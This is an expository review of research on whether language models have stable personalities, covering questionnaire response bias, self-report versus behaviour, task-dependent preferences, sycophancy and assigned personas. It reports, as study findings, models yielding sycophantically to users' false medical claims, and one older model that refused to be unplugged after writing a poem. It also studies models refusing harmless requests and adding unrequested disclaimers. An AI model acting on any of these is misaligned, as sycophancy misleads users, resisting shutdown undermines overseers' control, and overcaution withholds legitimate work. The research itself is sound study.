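Llama's score rose by 7 to 10 points when the wording changed, a substantial mean-level shift. But the two large models scored above the two small ones in every version, and the original scores correlate with those on the three reworded versions at 0.90, 0.89 and 0.78. The order of all four models on agreeableness never changed. Four models are far too few for a firm estimate, but these models look fairly consistent by the standard that Wang and colleagues applied to people.

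ChatGLM3-6B, one of the small models, also scored close to the scale's midpoint of 36 on every trait, with all five scores between 33 and 40 on the original version. The model may have moderate levels of all five traits, or it may have answered without much regard to the content of the statements.

### Answering by habit

Suppose a model answers 4, "agree", to every statement on a questionnaire. It would agree both that it worries about things and that it keeps its cool. Psychologists call the first statement forward-keyed, because agreeing raises the neuroticism score, and the second reverse-keyed, because agreeing lowers it. They score a reverse-keyed answer on a five-point scale by subtracting it from 6. The example below uses invented numbers and a questionnaire with as many forward-keyed statements as reverse-keyed ones.

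| Respondent | Average forward answer | Average reverse answer | Neuroticism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An anxious person who reads each statement | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A model that answers 4 to everything | 4 | 4 | 3 |

With forward-keyed statements alone, both would score 4 and the model would look anxious. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, turned this contrast into a test. They treat an answer as the sum of the trait $\theta$, noise, and a response bias $b$, which is a habit of answering towards one end of the scale whatever the statement. On a five-point scale, the expected averages are

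$$\bar{x}_{\text{forward}} = \theta + b, \qquad \bar{x}_{\text{reverse}} = 6 - \theta + b$$

The correlation $\rho$ between forward and reverse averages across respondents is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positive if they differ mainly in the habit. When noise is negligible, the habit's share of the variance between respondents is $(1+\rho)/2$.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five inventory to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. The correlations between ratings of statements describing a trait and ratings of statements describing its opposite were between −0.69 and −0.82 for people and between +0.61 and +0.81 for models. The habit of giving similar ratings regardless of what a statement says therefore accounted for 9–16% of the differences between people and 81–90% of the differences between models. Five models gave the same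 number for every statement, but the correlations stayed positive without them.

This also undermines the usual evidence that a questionnaire measures something coherent. Psychologists check whether answers to different items about a trait correlate, often with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, where values near 1 indicate high consistency. Across 29 scales and tasks, Meyer and colleagues found that the models' apparent consistency depended almost entirely on the share of reverse-keyed items. Alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 when nearly all items were keyed in the same direction. The consistency vanished on balanced scales, while in people it fell only modestly.

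Response bias can also affect measures that use tasks instead of statements. In one kind of task, a model chooses between a safe and a risky lottery. If the risky one is always option B, a model that tends to pick B regardless of what it offers will appear risk-seeking. Meyer and colleagues found that response bias was even stronger on their risk measures than on personality measures.

Most of the models tested were small open models, and half of these had no more than about 7.5 billion parameters. Bias averaged 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for the ten proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average human profile. On agreeableness and conscientiousness, the typical proprietary model was about as biased as the typical person. The finding therefore counts heavily against small models and less against capable ones, although Meyer and colleagues still found substantial bias in Claude Opus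 and GPT-5.4.

A given model's bias kept much the same direction and size across questionnaires of one type, which is the most awkward result for claims that personality is stable. A researcher who repeated such a test would get the same profile again and might mistake it for the model's personality.

### Whether there are five traits to measure

The scores also may not measure the traits they are named after. People's answers about being talkative are closely related to their answers about being outgoing, but only weakly related to their answers about worrying. Psychologists found five clusters of related answers, which they call the Big Five. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2023) reported that models' answers do not form the same clusters.

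In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested a personality inventory on 244 models from 49 families. They first checked whether its statements made sense for a language model and found that only adapted ones did. Even with the adapted inventory, four of the five traits were nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92 between them. Training a base model to follow instructions also shifted its scores towards the socially desirable end. These results suggest that the inventory mostly measures how far a model presents itself as a good assistant, and that its scores for "agreeable" and "conscientious" reflect the same thing.

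Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, so a questionnaire would be little help to an operator trying to choose the warmest one. This doesn't prove that models lack traits. If 244 people were all equally kind, differences between them would also account for almost none of the variation in a kindness score, even though each person was reliably kind. In an earlier conceptual paper, *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn and colleagues went further and argued that models' responses do not fully meet any of the six defining features of personality.

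### Self-description and behaviour

An inventory would still be useful if its scores predicted what a model does. Han and colleagues compared the self-reports of 12 models with their behaviour in the card game, the moral dilemmas, and tests of social bias and of whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and only 52% of those ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Only the largest Qwen model did clearly better than chance, with 82% of its links in the predicted direction.

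The test was hard to pass because Han and colleagues looked for links between traits and behaviour within each model, where trait scores differed only because of the prompt, the randomness setting and chance. They also found that instruction training reduces the variation in Big Five scores by about 40%, which left little variation to predict behaviour with. Mischel found that links between traits and single behaviours are weak in people too.

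*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) avoids both this difficulty and the complaint that statements written for humans do not suit models. Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models. The answers formed five clusters, which he named responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. The answers were highly consistent, and the same clusters appeared in both halves of the data.

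To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to everyday requests. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of the replies on the same five traits, and three language models rated all of them. If self-reports were accurate, models that described themselves as guarded would also have seemed guarded to the raters.

| Trait | Self-report with human ratings | Human ratings with model ratings |
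|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Guardedness is the clearest example. Human and model raters largely agreed about which models were cautious, so the models did differ, but their self-reports did not reflect the difference. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly above average. With only 25 models, each correlation is imprecise, but the confidence interval for the average correlation runs from −0.07 to 0.18, which excludes even a moderate link.

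Most of Contreras's items were general statements, but 60 were short scenarios with four possible responses. Both kinds were written to measure the same tendencies, but the models' rankings on one were unrelated to their rankings on the other, with an average correlation of −0.07. Each tendency had only five scenarios, so part of the mismatch may be measurement error. Even so, a model that calls itself cautious in general can't be assumed to choose the cautious option in a particular case.

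In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung et al. (2026) found that models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality also did not match their behaviour in practical tasks, and that some scores correlated negatively with it. An operator who picked the model with the least sexist answers could therefore get one that behaved worse than the others.

### The case for questionnaires

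Some researchers defend the method. Greg Serapio-García, Mustafa Safdari and colleagues concluded in 2023 that inventories can measure personality in models reliably and validly, and that the measured traits carry over into the text a model writes. Tosato and colleagues accept the reliability only for particular ways of prompting, but they still defend self-reports, citing work by Jan Betley and colleagues in which models could describe behaviours they had learned in training. This is reasonable, but describing one newly trained behaviour is different from ranking oneself correctly among 25 models on caution.

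*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), a more recent defence, reports coherent and fairly stable profiles, with personality traits more stable than symptoms of mental disorder. It leaves open whether the profiles are valid and does not check them against behaviour. These results do not answer the critics, because a response habit also produces stable profiles.

Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no dispositions. Many statements in human inventories, such as those about liking parties, only make sense for someone with a body or a social life, and researchers might find stable dispositions with a better instrument. Meyer and colleagues point to the word-rating study by Kriegmair and Wulff as a first step towards such an instrument.

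### Interpreting a changed score

Suppose an operator gives a model the same inventory under its customer-service prompt and its medical prompt, and the agreeableness score drops. The model may have become less agreeable, or its answering habit may have changed. The equations above show how much the second can matter. If a share $p$ of the items is reverse-keyed, the expected score is

$$\text{score} = \theta + (1 - 2p)\,b$$

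If one item in five is reverse-keyed, a one-point shift in the model's tendency to agree with items regardless of content changes the score by 0.6 points, even though the trait hasn't changed. The shift has no effect when half the items are reverse-keyed, so the operator should use a balanced inventory or score the two kinds of item separately in each context.

An unchanged score is no easier to interpret than a changed one. A model that answers 4 to every item gets the same score in every context, and a group of models that each always give a different number would keep the same rank order on any unbalanced scale. Balanced items would reveal these fixed answers, but they would not reveal that a model has learned to describe itself as a kind and careful assistant in every context while behaving differently from one task to the next.

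The inventory can therefore show whether a model describes itself the same way across prompts, which may matter to an operator whose users ask the model what it is like. It is a poor guide to which of two models will behave more warmly or cautiously. Contreras found an average correlation of 0.09 between models' self-ratings and people's ratings of them. At that level, people also give the higher rating to the model that rates itself higher on a trait only about 53% of the time. When other models rated samples of a model's replies, their ratings correlated with people's at 0.51, which would raise the figure to about 67%.

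## A model's default character at different tasks

Researchers can study a model's default character by assigning it no personality and changing only the task, instead of asking it to describe itself in a questionnaire. Trhlik and colleagues did this with five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and collected over 1.2 million choices.

Each prompt opened with a line that set a writing task, which was a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. A question with two options followed, and a closing line told the model to reason as part of that task. The model wrote up to 768 tokens (words or pieces of words) and named its choice on the last line. A neutral version asked only the question. Models often choose whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked every question with the options in both orders.

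### Choosing between countries

The first set of questions compared 15 countries. Four questions were matters of taste (which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture) and two were closer to matters of fact (which is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy). The researchers compared the writing tasks in pairs, testing, for example, whether Claude's choices about vibes differed between the news article and the Reddit post by more than chance would explain. They found such a difference in 37% of the 300 tests (40% for the questions of taste and 31% for the more factual ones).

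The figures for the controls on Llama-3.3-70B were much lower, at 10% for rewording and 5% for temperature. The significance threshold was also 5%, so the temperature result is about what chance alone would produce.

The number of significant tests doesn't show how far the choices moved. On questions of taste, changing the writing task moved a country by about one place out of 15 in Llama-3.3-70B's ranking, and the rankings from different tasks correlated at 0.92 on average. Rewording moved a country by about a third of a place across all six questions, with a correlation of 0.985. Llama-3.3-70B's tastes in countries therefore stayed recognisable across writing tasks, though they shifted slightly with the task.

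On matters of taste, Llama-3.3-70B ranked countries of the Global North an average of 2.7 places above those of the Global South under the neutral prompt, but only 0.7 places above them in the vlog script. All five models favoured the South more than their own average in the vlog script, and the North more than their average under the neutral prompt. An auditor who uses only bare questions would therefore tend to overestimate how much a model favours the North in writing tasks. On matters of fact, Llama-3.3-70B's gap stayed at 7.5 places, the largest possible, in every writing task.

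### Trading one outcome against another

The second experiment covered 50 outcomes, such as averting one death in South Asia, owing $10,000, saving 100 elephants, an AI system gaining unmonitored internet access, and nuclear war. For each writing task, Trhlik and colleagues gave every outcome a utility score $\mu$ and a noise level $\sigma$, using the Thurstone–Mosteller model. In this model, the probability of choosing outcome A over outcome B is

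$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. They set the score of "no change" to zero in every writing task, which gave the tasks a common reference point.

The overall ranking of the outcomes hardly depended on the task. Rankings from two different tasks correlated at 0.96 on average, mostly because every model prefers saving lives to receiving money and receiving money to owing it. Yet 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks. This is a lenient criterion because five tasks make ten pairs, and a change in any one of them counts. On average, 21.9% of outcomes changed rank significantly between two given tasks, and an outcome moved 2.5 places out of 50.

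A few of these small shifts matter. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from copying and modifying itself above averting a death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other three tasks. A developer who tested Claude's priorities only with bare questions would have missed this change in ranking.

The researchers also calculated exchange rates, the ratio of one outcome's score to another's. If a model gives a life saved a score of 3 and a million dollars a score of 1.5, it values the life twice as much as the money. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five writing tasks was 2.47 times the lowest. This figure somewhat overstates the instability because it compares the extremes of five estimates. Rates from two tasks typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Ratios also swing widely when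 the denominator is close to zero. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the rate falls to a third, although the model's preferences have barely changed. The rate between money and a human life, which has more practical meaning, varied 1.89-fold at the median.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models by most of these measures. The writing task changed its country choices in 33 of 60 tests, compared with 15 of 60 for Llama-3.1-8B, and its median exchange rate varied 3.68-fold. Part of this gap may reflect how easily a statistical test can detect Claude's shifts, because a model with steadier answers produces more significant results from shifts of the same size. When Llama-3.3-70B had to answer without reasoning first, its answers became more consistent when the options swapped places. The number of significant differences between tasks rose from 22 to 41 out of 60, even though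 the shifts between North and South became smaller. The outcome rankings allow a direct comparison of the size of the shifts. Claude's outcomes moved 2.6 places on average, almost the same as the average for all five models and less than Qwen's 3.0.

### Personality in free text

An appendix to the same paper is more relevant to the question of warmth or caution. Trhlik and colleagues asked nine models to write on 100 topics, from physics to sport, in each of the five formats. Each model wrote 500 texts per format. Two classifiers, small programs trained to score text, rated every text for the Big Five traits and six emotions. The researchers then subtracted the scores of a reference text on the same topic to correct for the mood of the topic itself.

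For each trait, they then divided the variation in average scores among the model, the writing task and the interaction between them. Averaged over all 11 traits and emotions, the model and the task each accounted for about 40% and the interaction for 19.8%. The fifth column below shows the average correlation between pairs of rankings, which is calculated from Kendall's W, their measure of agreement among the five rankings. The last column shows the gap between the highest and lowest average scores across all combinations of model and format.

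| Trait | Model | Task | Interaction | Average correlation between tasks | Range (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 50% | 31% | 19% | 0.78 | 0.2 |
| Agreeableness | 65% | 5% | 29% | 0.69 | 0.7 |
| Neuroticism | 42% | 43% | 14% | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| Openness | 37% | 49% | 14% | 0.59 | 1.3 |
| Extraversion | 50% | 34% | 16% | 0.51 | 0.3 |

The model mattered more than the task for agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion. The task mattered more for openness and only slightly more for neuroticism. Among emotions, disgust varied mainly with the model, while the task accounted for around 70% of the variation in fear, joy and sadness.

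Changing the task hardly moved the models' average agreeableness, the trait closest to warmth, but the effect varied more from model to model than it did for the other four traits. An operator's model could therefore be noticeably less agreeable than usual in news articles or school essays, even if models are on average equally agreeable in both.

The mean Kendall's W of 0.66 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.58. Much of the disagreement comes from the vlog, where rankings correlated at only 0.36 with those in the other four formats. This implies an average correlation of about 0.71 among those four. For extraversion and neuroticism, a model's rank in the vlog barely predicted its rank elsewhere.

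These rankings rest on gaps of typically 0.3 percentage points, and in 28% of cases a model's average score was statistically indistinguishable from that of the reference text. The models may have almost the same personality in writing, but the classifiers are probably insensitive too. The researchers also found that models used five to ten times as many contractions in vlog and Reddit reasoning as in neutral reasoning. Yet extraversion scores for news articles and vlog scripts differed by at most 0.3 points, so the scale probably misses much of what a reader would notice. Trhlik and colleagues conclude only that rankings of models on such traits are noisier than they look.

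The correlation of 0.58 can't be fairly compared with the human figures, because Mischel's were for single acts and Fleeson's were for weeks with much the same mix of situations. A fair comparison would require a group of people who each wrote hundreds of news articles and hundreds of vlogs.

The closest available human comparison comes from Reddit posts analysed by Harry and colleagues. Stable differences between people accounted for about 27% of the variation in those posts, compared with 40% for differences between models here. But the Reddit study had only three posts per person, and its two scoring methods correlated at only 0.06 when they measured the same trait, so we cannot tell from these percentages whether models are more consistent than people.

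### Whether the model is only voicing an audience

A model that picks Brazil for a vlog and Switzerland for a news article may have the same disposition in both cases and be predicting what each audience expects to hear, just as a speechwriter can praise farming to farmers and banking to bankers without changing her mind. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish a changed preference from a changed guess about what the user wants.

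Several of their results fit this objection. The vlog, which had the largest effect on the trait rankings, is also the only format that makes the model speak as the user. All five models shifted in the same direction in the vlog, as they would if they had all learned the same conventions of the genre. Llama-3.3-70B's gap on the factual questions didn't change, perhaps because no audience expects a different answer about life expectancy. The outcome experiment is also ambiguous because some outcomes, such as receiving a million dollars or owing a hundred, begin with "you". In a vlog script, "you" could easily mean the vlogger, so a change in the exchange rate might reflect a different person's finances.

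The objection makes little difference to an operator who publishes what the model writes, since readers see the choice but not the reason for it. It matters a great deal for predicting what the model will do next. If a user asks for advice once the script is finished, the model should behave normally if it was only voicing an audience, but its advice should change if the writing task has changed its disposition.

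Audience can't be the whole explanation, because irrelevant text with no audience also changes what models choose. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, borrowing the idea from experiments in which a pleasant smell made people more helpful. They collected 60 short stories and images that were pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell), and added them to unrelated moral questions. In one set of questions, the story came first and the word "Later" introduced the dilemma.

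The models tested were GPT-4.1 and three small open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In dilemmas with no clear right answer, the stories changed the probability of choosing a given action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Even in clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories reduced Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the moral action by 30 points on average.

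Most of that drop in Llama-3.2-3B came from adding a story to the prompt, whether or not the story was unpleasant. Compared with a neutral story, an unpleasant one lowered the probability of the moral action by at most 9 points in any model. The emotional content mattered more when the models judged other people's conduct. Unpleasant stories raised Gemma-3-4B's probability of calling an everyday action wrong by 48 points compared with no story, and by 53 points compared with a neutral one.

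Shaw and colleagues also tested longer dilemmas, using 250 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Unpleasant stories still changed the probability of some verdicts by up to 28 points, but the direction of the change differed between models. These posts resemble deployment more closely than one-sentence dilemmas do, because real conversations are full of irrelevant detail. An operator could expect such detail to affect a small model's judgements but could not predict the direction.

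An early experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models came closer to testing whether a writing task affects what a model says afterwards. The researchers placed a finished poem, short story, satire or opinion piece in the conversation, then asked an unrelated question about the model's own views. With stories in the conversation, an older model became less likely, and GPT-3.5 more likely, to endorse deontology, the view that duties and rules determine right and wrong whatever the consequences. In one exchange, a model that had agreed to be unplugged refused after writing a poem about fear and courage.

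The models were asked the question after they had finished writing, so they weren't choosing an answer to suit a story's readers. But on many of the nine topics tested, the average answer hardly changed. Conscientiousness also varied less between contexts in models with more fine-tuning, which suggests that training can make a trait more stable. The result shows that a task can affect later answers, but these models are several generations old, so it may not hold for current ones.

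A better experiment would change the audience and the task separately. Researchers could ask for one vlog aimed at retired diplomats and another aimed at teenagers, and see whether the model's choices follow the audience. They could also let the model finish a script and then have the user ask, in the same conversation, for advice on a real decision, such as where to spend a year abroad. The two explanations predict different results:

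| Test | If the model voices an audience | If the task changes its disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, different audience | Choices follow the audience | Choices stay the same |
| Request for advice after the script | Advice matches the neutral condition | Advice stays shifted |

The request for advice should concern countries that the script never mentioned. Otherwise, a model that repeated what it had just written would appear to have changed disposition. A third group of conversations, in which the model predicts what viewers would choose, would show whether the audience preferences it predicts are strong enough to explain the shift.

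### Beyond writing tasks

Models write news articles and vlogs for somebody else to read. Several studies from 2026 come closer to roles in which a model deals directly with the person it affects, such as tutor, medical adviser or customer-service agent.

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models fly a simulated drone through wind and obstacles, decide how urgently patients needed care, and manage an investment portfolio. In each task, the model rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-point scale from cautious to bold. They then estimated how bold the model was at each danger rating, to distinguish willingness to take risks from failure to notice them.

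Five of the six models kept the same order of boldness in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone but the most cautious with patients and money. Sun and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 1.00, or perfect agreement, after leaving Grok out. With Grok included, the rankings they describe give a W of about 0.62. Three unrelated rankings would average 0.33, and with so few models, 0.62 is not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

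The figure that includes Grok is more useful because an operator can't know in advance whether its own model is the exception. Part of Grok's shift may be noise. In the medical task, it made its most common decision at a given level of perceived danger only 66% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time. The models' ranking also changed across tasks on a second measure, how sharply they became more cautious as perceived danger rose. Their attitudes spanned a narrow range compared with those of 100 people who did the same tasks, so even a stable ranking distinguishes between models that behave fairly similarly.

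Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, compared making a choice with giving advice about it. They wrote 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behaviour, including organisation, modesty and several kinds of risk-taking. Each scenario offered two sensible courses of action. The model had to say what it would do itself, advise a user on an everyday matter, recommend a way to do a task, or do the task.

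Within a single one of these four settings, a model's profile across the 20 patterns was very consistent, with a correlation of 0.93 between two halves of the scenarios. Between settings, the correlation averaged 0.76. The two kinds of advice were the most alike, at 0.89, while first-person choices matched task profiles less well, at 0.63. How often a model chose a given kind of action typically varied by 23 percentage points across the four settings. A model that advises users to plan carefully may therefore plan less carefully when it does the task itself.

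The correlation of 0.76 probably overstates how stable each model's individual character is. If nearly all models prefer fairness to greed in every setting, each model's profile will correlate across settings for that reason alone. Liu and colleagues could remove this effect by comparing each model with the others in the same setting, as the summer-camp study did with children.

Studies of sycophancy in particular roles mostly find that it varies widely within the role. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), models answered medical questions while a user pressed a false claim. In longer exchanges, the odds of giving in were 16 times higher for a question that invited sycophancy than for an average question, and 5.6 times higher for a sycophantic model than for an average one. Users who said they were physicians had 2.62 times the odds of laypeople of getting the model to agree, so a model that gave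 in to laypeople 30% of the time would give in to self-described physicians about 53% of the time.

For tutoring, *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) reports sycophancy rates from 10.4% in biology to 17.5% in chemistry. The models that judged the replies disagreed in roughly 9 to 15% of cases, so the differences between subjects are uncertain. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found a clearer contrast: excessive praise was much more common in social and interpretive subjects than in reasoning. A model's sycophancy rate as a medical adviser or tutor is therefore an average over very different cases, and it depends on which questions the tester included.

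Personal advice is the main example of a task in which a model's default character hardly changes. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro 1,280 situations from 14 kinds of Reddit discussion. They used language models to sort the replies by whether they comforted, challenged or gave neutral practical help, and by whether they respected the person's grasp of reality and freedom to decide. Between 91% and 99.8% of the models' replies were of one kind, constructive reassurance, compared with 46% of the human replies. The models' share was higher whichever model did the sorting, though the size of the gap varied.

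Many different people wrote the human replies, so any one commenter might vary their approach as little as a model does. But the human replies as a group changed with the kind of problem, and the models' replies mostly did not. Harry and colleagues noticed something similar when they gave three models profiles of users in different states of mind. A panicking user and a confident one got essentially the same answer.

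Training seems to produce much of this uniformity. Kumar and colleagues also tested successive versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers release its intermediate versions. Reassurance made up 27% of replies before assistant training and 74% in the finished model. This uniformity is not always desirable, since someone in denial about a debt may need a challenge more than comfort.

Pressure from the user can make the reassuring default fail in another way. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated user argue with eight current models over five messages, and scored sycophancy separately from coldness towards the user's feelings. Both failures were most common in conversations about family and friends and least common in science and technology. So a model can be both more sycophantic and colder in the same domain, which a single scale from cold to agreeable would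 not show.

How the models ranked also depended on the system prompt, even though no prompt assigned a personality. Under a basic prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most sycophantic of the eight models, failing in 64.4% of the sycophancy scenarios. When the prompt told the models to put accuracy first, Gemini's rate fell to 7.4%, and Kimi K3 became the most sycophantic at 22.3%. Gemini's rate of cold or dismissive replies rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, and it overtook Grok 4.6, which had been the coldest by far. An operator who chose Gemini for its warmth and then added a sentence about accuracy to the system prompt could have ended up with the coldest model.

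## Personalities assigned by a prompt, followed across tasks

Instead of using a model's default character, an operator can write a personality into the system prompt, such as "You are kind, patient and cheerful", and use the same prompt for its shop, tutoring service and advice line. The operator will usually expect the personality to hold in all three. To test whether it does, researchers keep the persona description fixed and change the task.

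When the task stays the same, assigned personas vary little from one conversation to the next. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues ran their ADHD personas through 50 new conversations for every combination of model, persona and prompt wording. Differences between conversations under identical conditions accounted for only about 7% of the variation in the models' self-reports and the raters' scores. Personas with moderate symptoms varied more than those with weak or strong ones, perhaps because "moderate" leaves more room for interpretation. Some models also maintained a persona better than others over a long conversation. Between turns 6 and 18, the raters' scores for strong ADHD fell by 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 5.5 for GPT-5.1. The study did not test whether personas stay stable when the task changes.

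### One personality in four conversations

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, did change the job. They wrote ten prompts, each of which set one Big Five trait high or low with a few adjectives. The adjectives for high agreeableness, for instance, included kind, cooperative and warm. Each agent then talked to a second agent that had no assigned personality, in four settings:

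- **Small talk.** The agent answered three casual questions, such as what it liked to do in its free time.
- **Negotiation.** The agent was a buyer demanding a refund from a seller who wanted a bad review removed.
- **Group decision.** The two agents had to agree on the order in which to rescue five artworks from a museum fire, starting from opposite rankings.
- **Empathetic dialogue.** The agent comforted someone who had, for example, failed an exam again.

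A language model that knew the setting rated each agent's personality from 1 to 5. The high and low versions of a trait differed most in small talk and the group decision, and less in the negotiation and the empathetic dialogue, so personality looks dependent on the setting by this measure. It looks almost perfectly stable when measured by counts of different kinds of words. For positive emotion words, the agreeable agent scored 10.3 or 10.4 in all four settings, and the disagreeable one 4.6 or 4.7.

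In two of the settings, the researchers also recorded how often the agents reached an agreement:

| Assigned trait | Negotiation: high / low | Group decision: high / low |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0% / 0% | 90% / 50% |
| Conscientiousness | 10% / 0% | 50% / 60% |
| Extraversion | 10% / 20% | 80% / 40% |
| Agreeableness | 20% / 0% | 90% / 70% |
| Neuroticism | 0% / 10% | 90% / 30% |

All ten personas agreed more often in the group decision, where the average rate was 65%, than in the negotiation, where it was 7%. The differences between personas are much less certain than this mean-level shift. Every rate is a multiple of 10%, so each may come from only ten dialogues. If so, the difference between 20% and 0% is only two agreements.

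The concessions are more informative. Agreeable agents made larger ones in both tasks, as an operator would hope. By the end of the negotiation, agreeable buyers had given up more than 40% of the refund they first asked for, and disagreeable buyers less than 10%. For the group decision, Han, Kwon and Gratch added up how many places each artwork had moved in the agent's ranking. The total would be 12 if the agent completely adopted its partner's ranking. It was 6 or 7 for agreeable agents and below 3 for disagreeable ones. The researchers do not name the model they used, so it's hard to know how widely this applies.

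### The same game with a different story

These four conversations differed in goal, mood and subject, so they can't show which difference mattered. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, varied only the story. They built three detective games with the same four stages and the same four kinds of action: reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving around. In the first, a student investigates a disease outbreak on an island. In the second, a support engineer traces a computer fault, and in the third, a detective looks for a stolen diamond.

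The researchers wrote ten personas of about 80 words each, describing styles of learning such as "methodical" or "hands-on". Three models (Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B) played each persona in every game, for 1,890 sessions in all. The game's story accounted for 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. All three models talked most in the disease story, read most in the computer story and tested most in the diamond story.

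The persona's share was much larger for Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, but their personas differed far more than these ten fairly mild styles do, and their task never changed. To check whether the ten personas still differed from each other in stable ways, the researchers took 16 measures of behaviour and compared each persona with the other personas in the same game. For persona $p$, measure $f$ and game $g$, they calculated

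$$\hat{b}_{p,f}^{(g)} = \frac{b_{p,f}^{(g)} - \mu_f^{(g)}}{\sigma_f^{(g)}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation across personas in that game. They then correlated each persona's 16 values between games. A persona that is always more talkative than the others gets a high correlation even if everybody talks less in the computer story.

Five of the ten personas had a positive average correlation in all three models. The sociable learner, who prefers to find things out by conversation, had the highest average, 0.44, followed by the quick, intuitive persona. The "big-picture" thinker had the lowest, −0.13. Transfer also depended heavily on the model. The confident, decisive persona had a correlation of 0.73 in Llama and −0.15 in GPT-OSS-120B.

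Wang, Lester and Srivastava think that personas transfer when their descriptions contain "behavioral anchors", words that point to a particular action. Their first piece of evidence is that the number of anchors accounts for 65% of the variation in transfer. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they counted a measure as an anchor if the persona differed from the others on it in the same direction in all three games. Personas with many such measures will have high correlations across games almost by definition.

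Their experiment is better evidence. They rewrote the sociable persona so that "conversation and discussion" became "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making", and GPT-4o's score fell from 0.22 to 0.01. A similar rewrite of a second persona, who likes to consult every source once, lowered its score from 0.86 to 0.37. But the new wording is obscure as well as abstract, which may explain some of the drop. A fairer test would use plain but abstract words, such as "sociable".

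An operator would do better to write "ask the customer a question before looking anything up" than "be sociable", but the scenario will still affect how the model behaves. When researchers told GPT-4o that at least 60% of its actions had to be of one kind, the share it reached varied by 17 to 27 percentage points between games.

### From questionnaires to chat

The form of a task also matters. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, gave five open models personas defined by mood, occupation, Big Five traits or political views. The models filled in surveys, wrote an 800-word personal story and Facebook updates, and answered casual questions, with or without a follow-up. GPT-4o judged which characteristics each piece of writing showed.

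The researchers measured inconsistency by entropy, which is 0 if every reply shows the same characteristic and 1 if the replies are evenly split:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)}{\log |X|}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of replies that show characteristic $x$, and $|X|$ is the number of possible characteristics. If nine replies in ten are happy and one is sad, the entropy is 0.47. For Llama-3.3-70B, the entropy averaged 0.07 for mood, 0.23 for occupation, 0.27 for personality and 0.40 for politics.

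Reusens and colleagues found that personas were most consistent in surveys, stories and Facebook updates, and least consistent in chat. In chat, models were no more consistent on assigned characteristics than on unassigned ones. These results probably overstate how often models dropped the persona, because neutral replies were counted as inconsistent, and many were probably neutral only because the question was unrelated to the trait. For example, a model playing a socialist has little reason to mention taxes when asked about music. Asking a follow-up question, which gave the model more room to express the persona, raised consistency slightly.

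Antagonistic and careless personas were harder to sustain than kind and careful ones, because models tend to give socially desirable answers. Sad characters were also more introverted and less conscientious than happy ones, although nobody had requested those traits. An operator who wants a rude customer for staff training may therefore get a milder one, and an operator who wants a melancholy poet may get one who is also disorganised.

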